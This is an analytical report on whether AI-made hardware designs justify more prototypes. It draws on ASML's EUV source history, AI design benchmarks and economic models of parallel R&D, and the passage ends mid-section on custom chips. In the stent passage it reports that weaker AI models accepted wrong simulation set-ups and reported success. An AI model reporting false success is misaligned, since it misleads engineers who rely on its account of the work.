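# Whether cheap AI-generated designs increase the number of worthwhile hardware prototypes

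## Designs, prototypes and the cost of one more attempt

Engineers develop a new machine by designing it, building a prototype and testing whether the design is any good. AI systems are making the design work much cheaper, but building and testing still take money, parts and time. Chipmaking tools are an extreme case. EUV lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes them commercially, as Reuters reported in February 2026. Suppose ASML's engineers asked an AI system for a better light source and had a thousand designs by the end of the week. They would then have to decide how many to build.

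In this report, a design is a complete specification from which a workshop could build a machine or a part, so an idea for a new laser is not yet a design. A prototype is a physical machine or subsystem that engineers build to find out whether and how well a design works. When a company prototypes several designs for the same goal side by side, each design is a branch. A round is one cycle of designing, building, testing and analysing. Prototypes in the same round run in parallel, which saves time but prevents engineers from using the results from one to improve another. Evaluation means testing and measuring a prototype and working out why it behaved as it did.

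### From specification to redesign

An EUV light source fires carbon dioxide laser pulses at microscopic droplets of tin inside a vacuum chamber. The tin turns into plasma almost at once and gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, according to the trade magazine Bits&Chips.

Development starts with a specification. ASML needed 250 watts of EUV light for a machine to expose 125 wafers (the silicon discs that carry chips) an hour, as Hofman recounts in *Making EUV* (2022). An AI system can help write a specification and check it for contradictions, but the target depends on what chipmakers can afford.

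Engineers then work out the design, choosing the droplet rate, laser energy, pulse timing, vessel shape and materials. Almost everything absorbs EUV light, so the light has to travel through a vacuum, where materials that release gas cause trouble. This stage is all mental work, and it is where AI can cut costs most directly.

Simulation takes both mental work and machine time. An AI system can write the simulation model and read its output, but that doesn't make a slow calculation faster, and the model may be wrong. According to Wolff Zatezalo (2021), in *EUV light source engineers win Leibinger international award*, Alex Schafgans, one of the engineers on the light source, soon found that EUV in theory was vastly different from EUV in practice.

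The team then needs lasers from Trumpf and optics from Zeiss, two German firms with their own schedules. Technicians must assemble and align the parts and pump the air out of the vessel before anyone can run a test.

The testing went badly for a long time. ASML's first prototype source worked with its scanner, the part of the machine that prints, but produced only a hundredth of the intended average power. When the engineers tried a pre-pulse, an extra laser shot that hits each droplet before the main one, they struggled for nearly a month to reach one millijoule of output, when the goal was five. Later they aimed for more than 200 watts but could not get past 80.

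Wolff Zatezalo says the team took around 12 months to diagnose that stall. They had to identify what was working and how to scale it, and new data on one component, the seed isolation module, guided a redesign. The redesigned prototype reached 160 watts on the night before Christmas Eve. It soon passed 200 watts, once the engineers had set up the product's combination of pre-pulse and main pulse in the laboratory. Reaching 250 watts took another six months of engineering adjustments, although the team understood the science by then.

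The savings from AI are hardest to estimate for diagnosis. An AI system might have identified the right possible causes in an afternoon, but somebody would still have had to run the source and take the data.

The whole machine took even longer to develop. A small group at ASML began work on a prototype in 2001, and the company shipped the first two prototypes in 2006 and a pre-production machine in 2010. The first commercial product with EUV-made chips, a Samsung phone, came out in 2019. Jos Benschop, who launched the programme in 1997, had once expected volume production in 2006. Hofman and Wolff Zatezalo both work in ASML's communications department and wrote after the machine had succeeded, so their accounts probably make its development look smoother than it was.

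A working subsystem also needs further development before it becomes a working tool. In 2025 ASML tested a 1,000-watt source in San Diego. A spokesperson told Bits&Chips that no obstacles to industrialising it remained, but ASML told heise online, for its article *EUV Lithography*, that this was a research milestone and that the scanner needed changes to withstand the higher power permanently and move the masks, which carry the chip pattern, more quickly. The two statements are compatible if the first concerns only the source. Chipmakers gain nothing until the rest of the machine can use the extra power. TechSpot puts eventual output at more than 330 wafers an hour, compared with roughly 220 today, with a rollout planned before 2030.

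### What AI systems now do in hardware engineering

How realistic are the thousand designs? The best evidence comes from narrow tasks in which software can check the answer.

Routing a circuit board means drawing the copper traces that connect its components without breaking rules on spacing and width. *PCBRouteAgent* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses simple fixed rules to plan the order and rough path of the connections, then uses ordinary design software to draw the traces. If connections fail, a language model reads the failure reports and revises the plan. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the model, the system completed 94.9% of 99 small real-world designs, all 10 medium ones and 4 of 10 large ones with no serious rule violations. The rates for Freerouting, a conventional program, were 75% for small designs, 64% for medium and 30% for large.

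The academics tested their own system, but they used an outside benchmark, *PCBWorld* (2026), and its official checker. Running all 247 test boards with a cheaper model cost $4.77 in model fees, or about $20 per thousand attempts, though that model completed only one of the large boards. Passing the check also guarantees less than a buyer of circuit boards would want. The system was given the component positions, and on some fully connected boards it neglected pairs of traces that must run together to carry a signal properly.

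Mechanical parts differ because checking each candidate design takes hours. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra redesign a magnesium stent, a small mesh tube that a balloon expands inside an artery. The model could change about 1,650 values in the stent's geometry. Within 15 simulations, it lowered the main measure of strain by 32%, using $19 of model calls. On the same budget, Tosca, an established industrial optimiser, lowered it by about a tenth and then stopped improving.

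Each of those simulations took about two hours. A more faithful model of the whole deployment took 17 to 39 hours per run. An earlier AI design that was 25% better than the original in the simpler simulation was 14% less strained in this one. The agent could submit three candidates at once, but they mostly ran one after another because the group shared its software licences with colleagues. So simulators had already replaced designers as the scarce resource before anyone built hardware. A person still had to write the simulation set-up because weaker AI models accepted wrong set-ups and reported success.

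Mechanisms with moving parts are harder. *Can It Actually Work?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave four frontier models 46 design tasks, from clamps to alarm clocks and coin sorters, and judged the results in simulation. Between them, the models solved 34 tasks, but the strongest model solved only 5 of the 15 most complex. Results depended heavily on the tools and feedback available. GPT-6 Astra solved 22 tasks when a test system checked every required function and explained each failure, 8 when it had a simulator and guidance on using it, and 1 when it had only the written requirements. Each model had one attempt per task, so the exact counts are uncertain, but luck is unlikely to explain a gap between 22 and 1. A large batch of designs that have not been tested even in software may therefore contain very few that work.

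Simulators approximate contact and friction, and all four models did worst on tasks that depend on these effects. Tolerances, misalignment and variation in the material can determine whether real parts slide or jam. The team 3D-printed a few of the mechanisms as illustrations rather than as a measured test.

An older paper, *CADWorld* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), points to weaknesses later in the workflow. It tested agents on operating mechanical design software through its ordinary windows and menus. The best agent completed 17.5% of tasks, compared with 87% for a human expert, and no agent completed any task in machining, structural simulation or technical drawing. Newer models have since replaced the strongest ones tested, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the 17.5% figure is probably out of date.

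Companies that sell AI design systems have also published results, which need more care. In *Evaluating AI Agents for Industrial-Level Chip Floorplanning*, the Nova-Silicon Team (2026) compared its own system with general-purpose agents on one industrial chip. Floorplanning means positioning the large blocks of circuitry before other software places the small elements and wires. On a 100-point scale, using a formula the company wrote, its system averaged 58 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 31, while an earlier layout by a human engineer scored 92. The evaluation stopped before detailed wiring and final checks. The engineer's higher score is easier to believe than the company's lead over Astra, because the company has an obvious interest in beating Astra but none in losing to an engineer.

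*Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026) reports a best average score of 61% on 100 tasks in modelling mechanical parts, again with Claude Opus 5.5. The score includes partial credit, so it is not the percentage of parts that were right. Chen, Xia and Mao work for the software vendor gNucleus AI.

Cadence, one of the three companies that dominate chip design software, announced the "first fully autonomous" AI design engineer in June, according to Evertiq's *Cadence unveils fully autonomous virtual engineer for chip design* (2026). A Cadence director later narrowed the claim to "bounded Level 5 in one domain" in an interview for Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026). According to the same article, all the speed-up figures for such agents come from the vendors or their customers, and conventional software still checks what the agents propose.

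The start-up Verkor claims in a white paper that its agent turned a short written specification into the finished layout of a processor core in 12 hours, according to Kundu's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch*. Nobody had manufactured the chip when Tom's Hardware covered it. AI layout work has reached products elsewhere. Google used its AlphaChip tool for three generations of its AI processors, according to etn.se's *AI ska ge snabbare chipdesign*.

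All of these tasks are far simpler than designing an EUV light source, which combines plasma, lasers, optics and vacuum in one machine. Generating a thousand complete designs for such a machine is still hypothetical, but it is already affordable to generate many candidate designs for circuit boards and single parts.

### Designs to generate, prototypes to build

"How many?" has at least three meanings here, and people slide easily from one to another.

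How many designs to generate depends on the price of another candidate and on whether anyone can tell the good ones from the bad. In the Nova-Silicon test, GPT-6 Astra's four attempts at the same chip scored between 17 and 65, so a team that asked for several layouts and measured them all would do much better than a team that took the first. Thousands of candidates may make sense when each check costs pennies, but far fewer do when each check takes two hours of simulator time, even if the designs themselves are free.

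Developers must also decide how many prototypes to build for one goal, such as a light source that delivers 250 watts. In the early 2000s ASML worked with several potential source suppliers in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States before it chose the San Diego firm Cymer, which it bought in 2013. This kept more than one route open but required more than one development effort.

The total number of prototypes across all projects includes light sources, wafer stages (the moving tables that hold the silicon under the light), and machines that nobody would have attempted while design was expensive. If cheap design makes ten new subsystems worth trying and teams build one prototype of each, workshops receive ten more orders, but no team has built a second variant. A boom in prototyping would therefore be poor evidence that teams should build more variants for each goal.

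For a single goal, another prototype is worth building only if its expected benefit exceeds its full cost. The full cost covers the design, parts, assembly and evaluation, including time on test equipment that other branches could have used. The expected benefit is what the prototype adds to those already under way. It may succeed where they fail, perform better, or reveal something that improves the next round. If the others are likely to succeed anyway, another prototype adds little, even if its design is good.

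This rule does not include the number of candidate designs. Cheap design lowers one part of the cost of each branch and, with good simulation, also improves the best candidates. Better candidates make a prototype more likely to work, which favours building it, but they also make the first prototype more likely to suffice, which weakens the case for a second. Which effect is larger depends on the numbers.

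The value of another prototype also depends on how much waiting time it saves. ASML's engineers spent around a year finding out why their light source would not exceed 80 watts. A second prototype without the fault could have saved much of that year and might have justified a very high cost, but one that stalled at 80 watts for the same reason would have been worth little more than the data it produced.

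## How the best number of prototypes is calculated

Economists took up this problem long before AI could generate designs, because the US military often paid rival teams to develop the same aircraft or missile. In 1961 the economist Richard Nelson, who had studied Air Force research at the RAND Corporation, published a small example with invented numbers. Scherer (2011) retells it in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* and points out what Nelson missed.

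### Nelson's fighter aircraft

The Air Force wants a new fighter and has several designs that look equally promising. Building and flying a prototype of one design costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The flight tests show whether the design is good or poor. Each design has a 0.4 probability of being good. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months before it is ready. A poor one also works eventually, but it needs another $100 million and 50 months.

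With a single prototype, the Air Force should expect to spend $90 million (10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100) and wait 58 months. With two, it spends $20 million on prototypes, but the chance of having only poor designs to choose from falls from 0.6 to 0.36. This lowers the expected total cost to $88 million and the expected wait to 50.8 months. The second prototype is therefore worth building for the money it saves, even if the shorter wait has no value.

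A third prototype raises the expected cost to $90.8 million but delivers the fighter about four months sooner. Nelson assumed that the Air Force would pay $1 million for every month saved, which makes three the best number. His assumptions give these results for one to four prototypes:

| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost plus $1 million per month |
|---|---|---|---|
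| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |

A good design saves $50 million and 30 months compared with a poor one, a saving worth $80 million at Nelson's price of delay. An extra prototype adds that saving only if it is good and all the others are poor. For the third prototype, the chance of this is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144, so it is worth $11.5 million and costs $10 million. The fourth is worth only $6.9 million, which is less than it costs.

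Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, had already listed the conditions that favour parallel projects: the Air Force is seeking a large technical advance, it is quite unsure which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. Under the last condition, ASML would have a better case for duplicating a light source than an entire EUV machine.

### Building one at a time

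Scherer, a Harvard economist who had studied weapons programmes in the same period, thinks Nelson's price of delay doesn't account for where the cost comes from. A finished project brings in benefits year after year, and a late one loses the benefits for the months it is delayed. The price of a month's delay should therefore be calculated from the value of the finished product.

He also objects that Nelson compared only strategies in which all the prototypes start together. The Air Force could build one, test it, and start a second only if the first turned out poor. If it tries up to three designs this way, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million, lower than for any parallel strategy, but the expected time rises to 65.7 months.

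If each month of delay costs $1 million, trying designs one at a time costs about $146 million, compared with $137 million for building three at once. Nelson's answer therefore holds despite Scherer's objection, but only because he assumed that delay is fairly expensive. If a month of delay cost less than about $540,000, trying up to three designs in turn would be cheaper than building three at once.

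The atomic bomb programme is an extreme example of a project in which delay does serious harm. Scherer recounts that the US authorities initially backed five ways of producing the material for the bomb, although they expected each to cost about $100 million, and took four into production. The officials' ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were among the favourites in December 1941, but officials cancelled the centrifuge plant less than a year later. If they had tried one method at a time, they could easily have lost that time.

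### When one success is enough

Nelson's fighter always works eventually, but many prototypes fail to meet the requirement. The pass/fail model covers this case. Let V be the value of a success, p the chance that a single prototype succeeds, and c the full cost of one more prototype. A second success adds no value. All the prototypes have the same p and c, start together, and succeed or fail independently. Assuming independence is optimistic, since several designs may share a flaw.

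The chance that all n prototypes fail is (1 − p)^n, so the expected gain from building n of them is

V × [1 − (1 − p)^n] − n × c.

The nth prototype makes a difference only if the other n − 1 fail and it succeeds. A developer should therefore build the nth prototype as long as

V × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) ≥ c.

Ding and Eliashberg (2002), in *Structuring the New Product Development Pipeline*, solved the same model for drug development. They proved that the expected gain has a single peak, so once another prototype isn't worth its cost, no larger number is better. If the first prototype is worth building, the best n is 1 + ln(Vp/c) / [−ln(1 − p)], rounded down.

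In this example with invented round numbers, a working subsystem is worth $1 billion, and each prototype costs $20 million and has a 20% chance of success. The first prototype adds $200 million of expected value. The second adds $160 million, since there is a 20% chance that the first has already succeeded. Each further prototype adds 80% as much as the one before. The tenth adds $26.8 million, the eleventh $21.5 million and the twelfth $17.2 million. The developer should build 11, because the twelfth would add less than it costs.

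Those 11 prototypes cost $220 million and have a 91% chance of producing at least one success. The expected gain after costs is $694 million, compared with $180 million for a single prototype. Most of the 11 will probably fail, and the developer needs only one even if several succeed. A manager who later judged the programme by how many prototypes went unused would probably cut it too far.

A small error in the number of prototypes makes little difference. Building 8 gives an expected gain of $672 million and building 14 gives $676 million, both about 3% less than building the best number, 11. With larger errors, building too few is worse than building too many. The developer gives up $184 million of expected gain by building 4 prototypes and $72 million by building 18.

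The best number also rises slowly with the value of success. The developer should build 14 prototypes if the subsystem were worth $2 billion, and 21 if it were worth $10 billion. For a given p, the best number depends only on the ratio of V to c, and each doubling of that ratio adds about three prototypes.

Ding and Eliashberg found the same slow growth when they worked out how many experimental HIV vaccines to test. They extended the model to three phases of clinical trials, which cost $2 million, $4 million and $13 million per vaccine and had pass rates of 75%, 48% and 63%. They calculated that a company expecting to earn $130 million from a vaccine should have started with five candidates. For the public as a whole, they valued a vaccine at $113.5 billion, which raised the number to 34. Increasing the value almost 900 times therefore increased the best number of candidates only about seven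 times.

The $113.5 billion is very rough because it treats the entire national cost of treating HIV, continuing indefinitely, as money that a vaccine would save. But even a large error would change the best number of candidates only modestly. Companies at the time rarely pursued more than three, and Ding and Eliashberg concluded from this and other cases that drug firms were spending too little on development. They may be right, but their model leaves out the possibility that similar vaccines fail for the same reason. A company that expected related candidates to fail together might sensibly have tested fewer than five.

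### Why a lower success chance does not always mean more prototypes

Scherer concludes that developers should pursue more parallel paths when each path is less likely to succeed. This holds over much of the range but breaks down at the bottom. The following figures keep V at $1 billion and c at $20 million and change only the success chance:

| Success chance of each prototype | Best number to build | Chance of at least one success | Expected gain after costs |
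|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | – | – |
| 3% | 14 | 35% | $67 million |
| 5% | 18 | 60% | $243 million |
| 10% | 16 | 81% | $495 million |
| 20% | 11 | 91% | $694 million |
| 50% | 5 | 97% | $869 million |
| 90% | 2 | 99% | $950 million |

An extra prototype adds little when p is high, because one of the others will probably succeed anyway, or when p is very low, because it will probably fail too. The first prototype has an expected value of V × p, so it loses money on average if p is below c/V, which is 2% here. Later prototypes are worth even less, so the developer should then build none.

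Ding and Eliashberg prove that the best number of prototypes rises to a peak and then falls as the success chance p increases. The peak is roughly V/(2.7c). In this example V is 50 times c, so the best number peaks at about 18, when the success chance is about 5.3%.

A second prototype adds V × p × (1 − p), which is never more than a quarter of V, so when a prototype costs more than that, the only sensible choices are one prototype or none. This limit would matter most for complete machines, which cost far more to duplicate than their parts.

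Relying on an estimate is risky on the steep part of the curve, just above break-even. Suppose engineers believe that each prototype has a 3% chance of success and build 14 for $280 million. If the true chance is 1%, the programme's expected value is about $131 million, less than half its cost. Engineers would struggle to tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance for a machine that nobody has built before.

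Scherer's calculations come close to showing the limit. He considered research trials that each cost $1,000 and have a 1% chance of success. A success brings in $25,000 a year until year 25, and he discounts future money at 6% a year. If all the trials have to run in the first year, the best number is 108, which gives a 66% chance of at least one success.

The pass/fail formula reproduces this result. Benefits of $25,000 a year from year 2 to year 25 are worth about $296,000 at the start. With V at $296,000, p at 0.01 and c at $1,000, the 108th trial adds slightly more than $1,000 in expected benefit, and the 109th adds slightly less.

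With these values, the peak is at a success chance of about 0.9%. Scherer studied success chances from 1% to 20%, so nearly all of the rising part of the curve lay below his range. If the benefits are only $10,000 a year, the peak moves into his range, and the formula gives 17 trials at a success chance of 1% and 35 at 5%. Scherer found that no strategy made a profit when the benefits were $7,500 a year or less and the success chance was 1%.

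Programmes of a hundred trials make sense only when each trial is very cheap compared with the value of success. Scherer likens his 1% case to early drug tests in animals. Edison reportedly tried 1,600 materials for the filament of his lamp, and DuPont made 81 compounds on the way to nylon but took only five into further experiments. A prototype of an EUV subsystem costs far more than a lamp filament, so success would have to be worth far more to justify a similar number of trials.

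Scherer also calculated what happens when researchers can spread the trials over several years and stop as soon as one succeeds. They should plan for up to 174 trials over two years or up to 264 over four, though they would often need far fewer. The expected development time rises from 1 year to 1.42 years with a two-year plan and to 1.92 years with a four-year plan. Allowing a second year raised profits substantially, even though Scherer assumed that researchers learn nothing from their failures. Third and fourth years added little profit.

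### When a better result is worth more

An EUV light source becomes more valuable as its power rises above 250 watts. When better performance keeps adding value like this, a developer builds several prototypes and picks the best. The value of each extra prototype is the amount by which it is expected to improve on the best of the others.

*An Extreme-Value Model of Concept Testing* (Dahan and Mendelson, 2001) applies extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest or smallest of many values, to this problem. The simplest version assumes that a prototype's value follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer upper tail. Its scale, b, measures how widely the values spread, and the standard deviation is about 1.28 times b.

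If m is the most likely value of a prototype, the chance that a single prototype is worth no more than x is

exp(−exp(−(x − m)/b)).

The best of n prototypes is worth no more than x only if all n of them are. If they are independent, the chance of this is the single-prototype chance raised to the power n, which can be rewritten as

exp(−exp(−(x − m − b ln n)/b)).

This is the same curve moved upwards by b ln n. Building n prototypes instead of one therefore raises the expected best value by b ln n. The gain from the nth prototype is about b/n, and it covers the cost as long as b/n is at least c. The best number is therefore

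n = b/c.

If b is $100 million and each prototype costs $20 million, the developer should build five. The best of five is expected to be worth $161 million more than a single prototype, and the four extra prototypes cost $80 million. The total cost is $100 million, which equals b. The total equals b at any cost per prototype, c, as long as b/c is a whole number and the project is worth starting.

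In Dahan and Mendelson's rule, b measures the uncertainty in profit, not its size. *Evaluation of a Strategic Method to Improve Prototype Performance with Reduced Cost* (Camburn, Jensen and colleagues, 2015) correctly describes the rule as that uncertainty divided by the cost of each prototype. A later review, *Design prototyping methods* (Camburn, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2017), replaces the uncertainty with "potential profit", which could badly mislead a developer. If every design were certain to earn the same profit, one prototype would be enough, even if that profit were $1 billion.

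The formula also assumes that the developer can tell which prototype is best. When measurements are noisy, a mediocre prototype can get the highest score by luck. According to *Optimal Prototyping with Noisy Measurements*, a firm that tests prototypes in sequence may even do best by launching one that did not score highest.

Building prototypes one at a time changes the calculation, as in Nelson's example. *Sampling with Costs* (2015) gives a rule for deciding whether to try again, which compares the cost of another attempt with the expected improvement over the best result so far. With b at $100 million and c at $20 million, the developer should continue until another prototype would have less than about a one-in-five chance of beating the best so far.

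Building prototypes one at a time takes just over five on average, about as many as the developer would build all at once. The expected gain is about $37 million higher, because the developer can stop after an early success and keep going after poor results. It also takes about four more rounds, so the advantage disappears if each extra round of delay costs more than roughly $9 million.

An experiment by Camburn and colleagues in 2015 suggests another reason to doubt that prototypes behave like independent draws. Pairs of engineering and design students built devices to carry a sheet of paper as far as possible down a hallway. Among teams that tried a second concept, the first travelled 5.79 metres on average and the second 12.19 metres. Independent draws from the same distribution would have averaged the same distance. The teams chose whether to try a second concept, and those with poor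 first concepts had more reason to do so. They probably also learned from the first attempt, which they couldn't have done if they had built both at once.

### How the chance of an exceptional result changes the answer

The Gumbel curve is convenient, but real designs may not follow it. The upper tail of the distribution, which describes how quickly exceptional results become rare, matters most. According to *The Three Extreme Value Distributions* (Hansen, 2020), the distribution of the largest value in a sample can take only three shapes, called Weibull, Gumbel and Fréchet.

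The Weibull shape arises when values have a hard upper limit. A mirror cannot reflect more than 100% of the light that reaches it, so once a few prototypes come close to that limit, there is little left to gain. If all values up to the limit are equally likely, doubling the number of prototypes roughly halves the distance between the best one and the limit.

The Gumbel shape arises when exceptional values have no fixed limit but become rare quickly. If the individual values themselves follow a Gumbel curve, every doubling of n adds the same amount, about 0.69b, to the expected best value. The normal distribution has a thinner tail, so each doubling adds a little less than the one before. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), which applies this mathematics to repeated attempts by AI agents, approximates the expected best of n normal draws as the average plus σ√(2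 ln n), where σ is the standard deviation.

The Fréchet shape has a thick tail, so results far above anything seen so far remain possible. Suppose that, among the best results, a result twice as valuable is eight times as rare. Doubling the number of prototypes then raises the expected best result by about 26%, so each doubling adds more value than the last. The gain from each additional prototype still falls, but slowly enough to justify many more attempts.

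How much this matters depends heavily on the cost of a prototype. Give all four distributions the same standard deviation, $128 million, which matches the Gumbel example with b at $100 million. The best numbers are then:

| Distribution of prototype values | At $20 million each | At $1 million each |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, with a hard upper limit | 4 | 20 |
| Normal | 4 | about 50 |
| Gumbel | 5 | 100 |
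| Fréchet, with twice the value eight times as rare | 6 | about 500 |

The shape of the tail of the value distribution hardly affects the best number of prototypes when they are expensive, but can change it by a factor of 25 when they are cheap. A developer who has built only a handful of machines will have seen almost nothing of this tail, so the estimate of its shape has to come from elsewhere. The distribution has to describe value rather than physical performance, because a modest gain in watts could be worth a great deal if it made a new generation of chips possible.

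### Scherer's dartboard

In the samples Scherer cites, profits had a thick tail, with the most profitable tenth of innovations accounting for between 48% and 93% of the total. To see how many attempts such payoffs justify, he simulated a dartboard with 100 cells, each holding a payoff. Most payoffs were small and a few were enormous. The thrower could not aim, paid for every dart and earned nothing for hitting a cell again. Scherer tried between 5 and 100 throws on each of 40 randomly generated boards.

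When a throw cost $4,000 or less, the net payoff was highest at 100 throws, the most he tested. At $6,000 a throw, the average net payoff was about $121,000 with 20 throws and $150,000 with 50. At $8,000, it was about $81,000 with 20 throws and $63,000 with 40. The best number of attempts therefore falls as each one becomes more expensive, as it does in both formulas.

The exact numbers are much less reliable. The largest payoff on a board ranged from $58,000 to more than $1 million, so a few lucky hits could move the averages even across 40 boards. Scherer noticed that the 20-throw trials had been unusually lucky. He concluded only that, when costs are close to the average payoff, the best number is between 15 and 40.

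He also worked out what a thrower with perfect aim would do. At $2,000 a throw, the thrower would hit the 39 cells worth more than the dart and then stop, while someone throwing blind would do best with at least 100 throws. At $8,000 a throw, the best numbers were 19 with perfect aim and 20 throwing blind, so poor aim led to many more attempts only when they were cheap.

The dartboard model fits a drug company better than a team that needs one light source, because Scherer adds up the payoffs from every different cell, as if each successful product could be sold alongside the others. A team that will use only its best prototype gains from a second good one only if it is better than the first, so at the same cost per attempt it should build fewer prototypes than the dartboard model gives.

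## Fabrication cost when design is nearly free

If AI made design free, the full cost of one more prototype, c, would fall only by the amount spent on design.

Suppose the $20 million subsystem in the pass/fail example costs $4 million to design, $10 million to fabricate and $6 million to evaluate. Free design lowers the cost per prototype, c, to $16 million. The twelfth prototype adds $17.2 million of expected value, which now exceeds its cost, but the thirteenth adds only $13.7 million, so the developer should build 12 prototypes instead of 11.

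Free design raises the expected gain from $694 million to $739 million. Of that increase, $44 million comes from saving $4 million on each of the 11 prototypes the developer would have built anyway, and only about $1 million comes from the twelfth prototype.

In Nelson's fighter example, halving the cost of a prototype from $10 million to $5 million increases the number the Air Force should build only from three to four. A fifth would be worth $4.1 million, less than it would cost.

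### How large design's share has to be

Let s be design's share of the cost of one more prototype. Free design leaves a cost of (1 − s)c. Under the Gumbel rule, which applies when better performance keeps adding value, the best number is b/c, so free design multiplies it by 1/(1 − s). In the pass/fail model, free design instead adds

ln(1/(1 − s)) / [−ln(1 − p)]

prototypes, before rounding. With the same invented numbers as before (V at $1 billion, p at 20%, b at $100 million and c at $20 million), the best whole numbers are:

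| Design's share of the cost | Cost per prototype once design is free | 1/(1 − s) | Best number, pass/fail | Best number, Gumbel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $20 million | 1 | 11 | 5 |
| 10% | $18 million | 1.11 | 11 | 6 |
| 20% | $16 million | 1.25 | 12 | 6 |
| 50% | $10 million | 2 | 14 | 10 |
| 90% | $2 million | 10 | 21 | 50 |

In the pass/fail example, each prototype is worth 20% less than the one before, so a 20% cut in cost justifies exactly one more. Under the Gumbel rule, the value of extra prototypes falls more slowly, and the fiftieth is still worth $2 million. The pass/fail column fits a developer who only needs a light source to reach 250 watts. The Gumbel column is closer to the case of a developer who profits from every additional watt, and there free design could justify many more prototypes if design had been most of the cost.

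The share s should include only the design work that each additional variant needs. Engineers write the specification, the simulation model and much of the test software once, and every variant uses them. An AI system that does this shared work for free saves the project money but does not change c.

### Reprogrammable chips and circuit boards

Fabrication costs almost nothing on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can change by loading a new file. *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how one engineer used Claude models to develop an encryption accelerator on an FPGA in about six months. The engineer loaded dozens of builds onto the hardware, and the team released version 89.

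These builds were successive revisions of one design rather than rival designs. If a new build costs almost nothing to load, engineers have little reason to prepare ten alternatives in advance, because they can learn from each failure before the next attempt.

Fabrication became cheap, but testing did not. The AI succeeded in 85% of documentation tasks and 77% of research tasks, but in only 50% of tasks that involved getting the design to run on the hardware. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to faults that left no trace in any file the model could read. One fault blocked about one in 20 data transfers but stayed hidden for weeks because the test program recovered from it automatically. The standard tests all missed another, which appeared only in an eight-hour run with random inputs. The percentages are rough because they come from the team's own log of a single project, but they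 suggest that evaluation will make up most of c once design and fabrication are both nearly free.

Circuit boards take a few days to make. The start-up Quilter sells AI software that lays them out, and its *Project Speedrun* describes using the software on two boards that together form a small computer. The company claims that its engineer needed 38.5 hours to clean up the AI's layouts, while professional designers had quoted 428 hours to do the job by hand.

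The quote for laying out the baseboard alone by hand was 238 hours, or about 30 working days. The manufacturer made the bare board in three days and assembled it in another three, so manual layout would have taken more than 80% of the time between a finished circuit diagram and an assembled board. Quilter did not publish what the boards cost, so design's share of the total cost is unknown, but it may well be high.

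With a high share, the formulas would allow many more variants. Quilter's software returned several ranked candidates, but the company describes building only one layout for each board. Both layouts worked the first time, so the company didn't need others. The boards also had an easier start than most new ones. Quilter (2025) acknowledges that the team copied an existing design by the chipmaker NXP and had already built both boards from the human layout, which confirmed that the circuit and parts worked.

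Hardware teams often plan for as many as three to five respins (new versions of a board that fix faults in the previous one), according to the company statement in PCD&F's *Quilter AI Tool Lays Out Complete Computer Design in Less Than Week*. If AI layouts do work the first time, engineers will build fewer boards per project.

Engineers can also compare many candidate designs without building them. In *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers*, Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2026) laid out part of a radio amplifier by combining a neural network with a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates over many generations. They compared the candidates in software, then built a prototype and measured an output of about 25 watts.

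### Rocket engines

LEAP 71, a Dubai company, generates rocket engines with a program called Noyron. The company's founders wrote physical models and manufacturing rules into the program by hand, so it is quite different from a language model, but it does make new designs almost free. *Behind the scenes at world first hot fire test*, TCT Magazine's article on the first test in June 2024, reports that an ordinary laptop could generate a model in an hour and a faster computer in as little as 15 minutes. LEAP 71 had changed the propellant two weeks before manufacturing, and the program redesigned the engine to suit.

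The physical work was much slower. A firm in Munich printed the engine in copper alloy, and a university workshop in Sheffield machined it but ran out of time to finish some of the inner bores. At the test site, engineers had to clean metal particles and what was probably cutting fluid out of the engine. They had time to fit sensors in only half the ports. The engine then fired twice, for 3.5 and 12 seconds. Airborne Engineering, which operates the site, confirms the test in *LOX/Kerosene engine test for LEAP71*.

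LEAP 71 test-fired four engines in four days in December 2024, according to TCT Magazine's *LEAP 71 successfully hot fire tests additively manufactured aerospike engine*. One was an aerospike, which has a central spike instead of the usual bell-shaped nozzle. It worked on the first attempt but ran hotter than intended, and the company decided not to risk another run. By the time the article appeared, Noyron had generated revised versions of all the engines.

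The company later claimed to have taken two larger engines from specification to firing in less than three weeks. One of them, another aerospike, fired only once because of problems at start-up. According to 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines*, LEAP 71 had tested about one engine a month over the previous 18 months. A laptop that took an hour to design each engine could have generated more than 700 designs a month.

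LEAP 71 has therefore built many prototypes, but not as competing designs for the same job. It made each engine different to find out where Noyron's predictions were wrong. It chose the aerospike expecting to learn less from another engine like the one it had just tested.

The reports on these engines give no costs, so we cannot work out design's share of c from them. But if a new design already takes only an hour, making design even cheaper cannot lead to many more engines. Larger engines also take longer to make. LEAP 71's next aerospike, which has ten times the thrust, took 289 hours of continuous printing, according to 3D ADEPT's *A 200 kN 3D printed aerospike rocket engine* (2026). The customer, Aspire Space (2026), announced in March that the engine was complete and planned to fire it later in the year.

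### Custom chips

To make a custom chip, a factory needs a set of masks, one for each patterned layer. The most advanced chips have more than 60 patterned layers, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor*. A full set of masks for the older 16/14-nanometre generation costs around $5 million, according to the chip vendor VBsemi, which attributes the figure to the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS).

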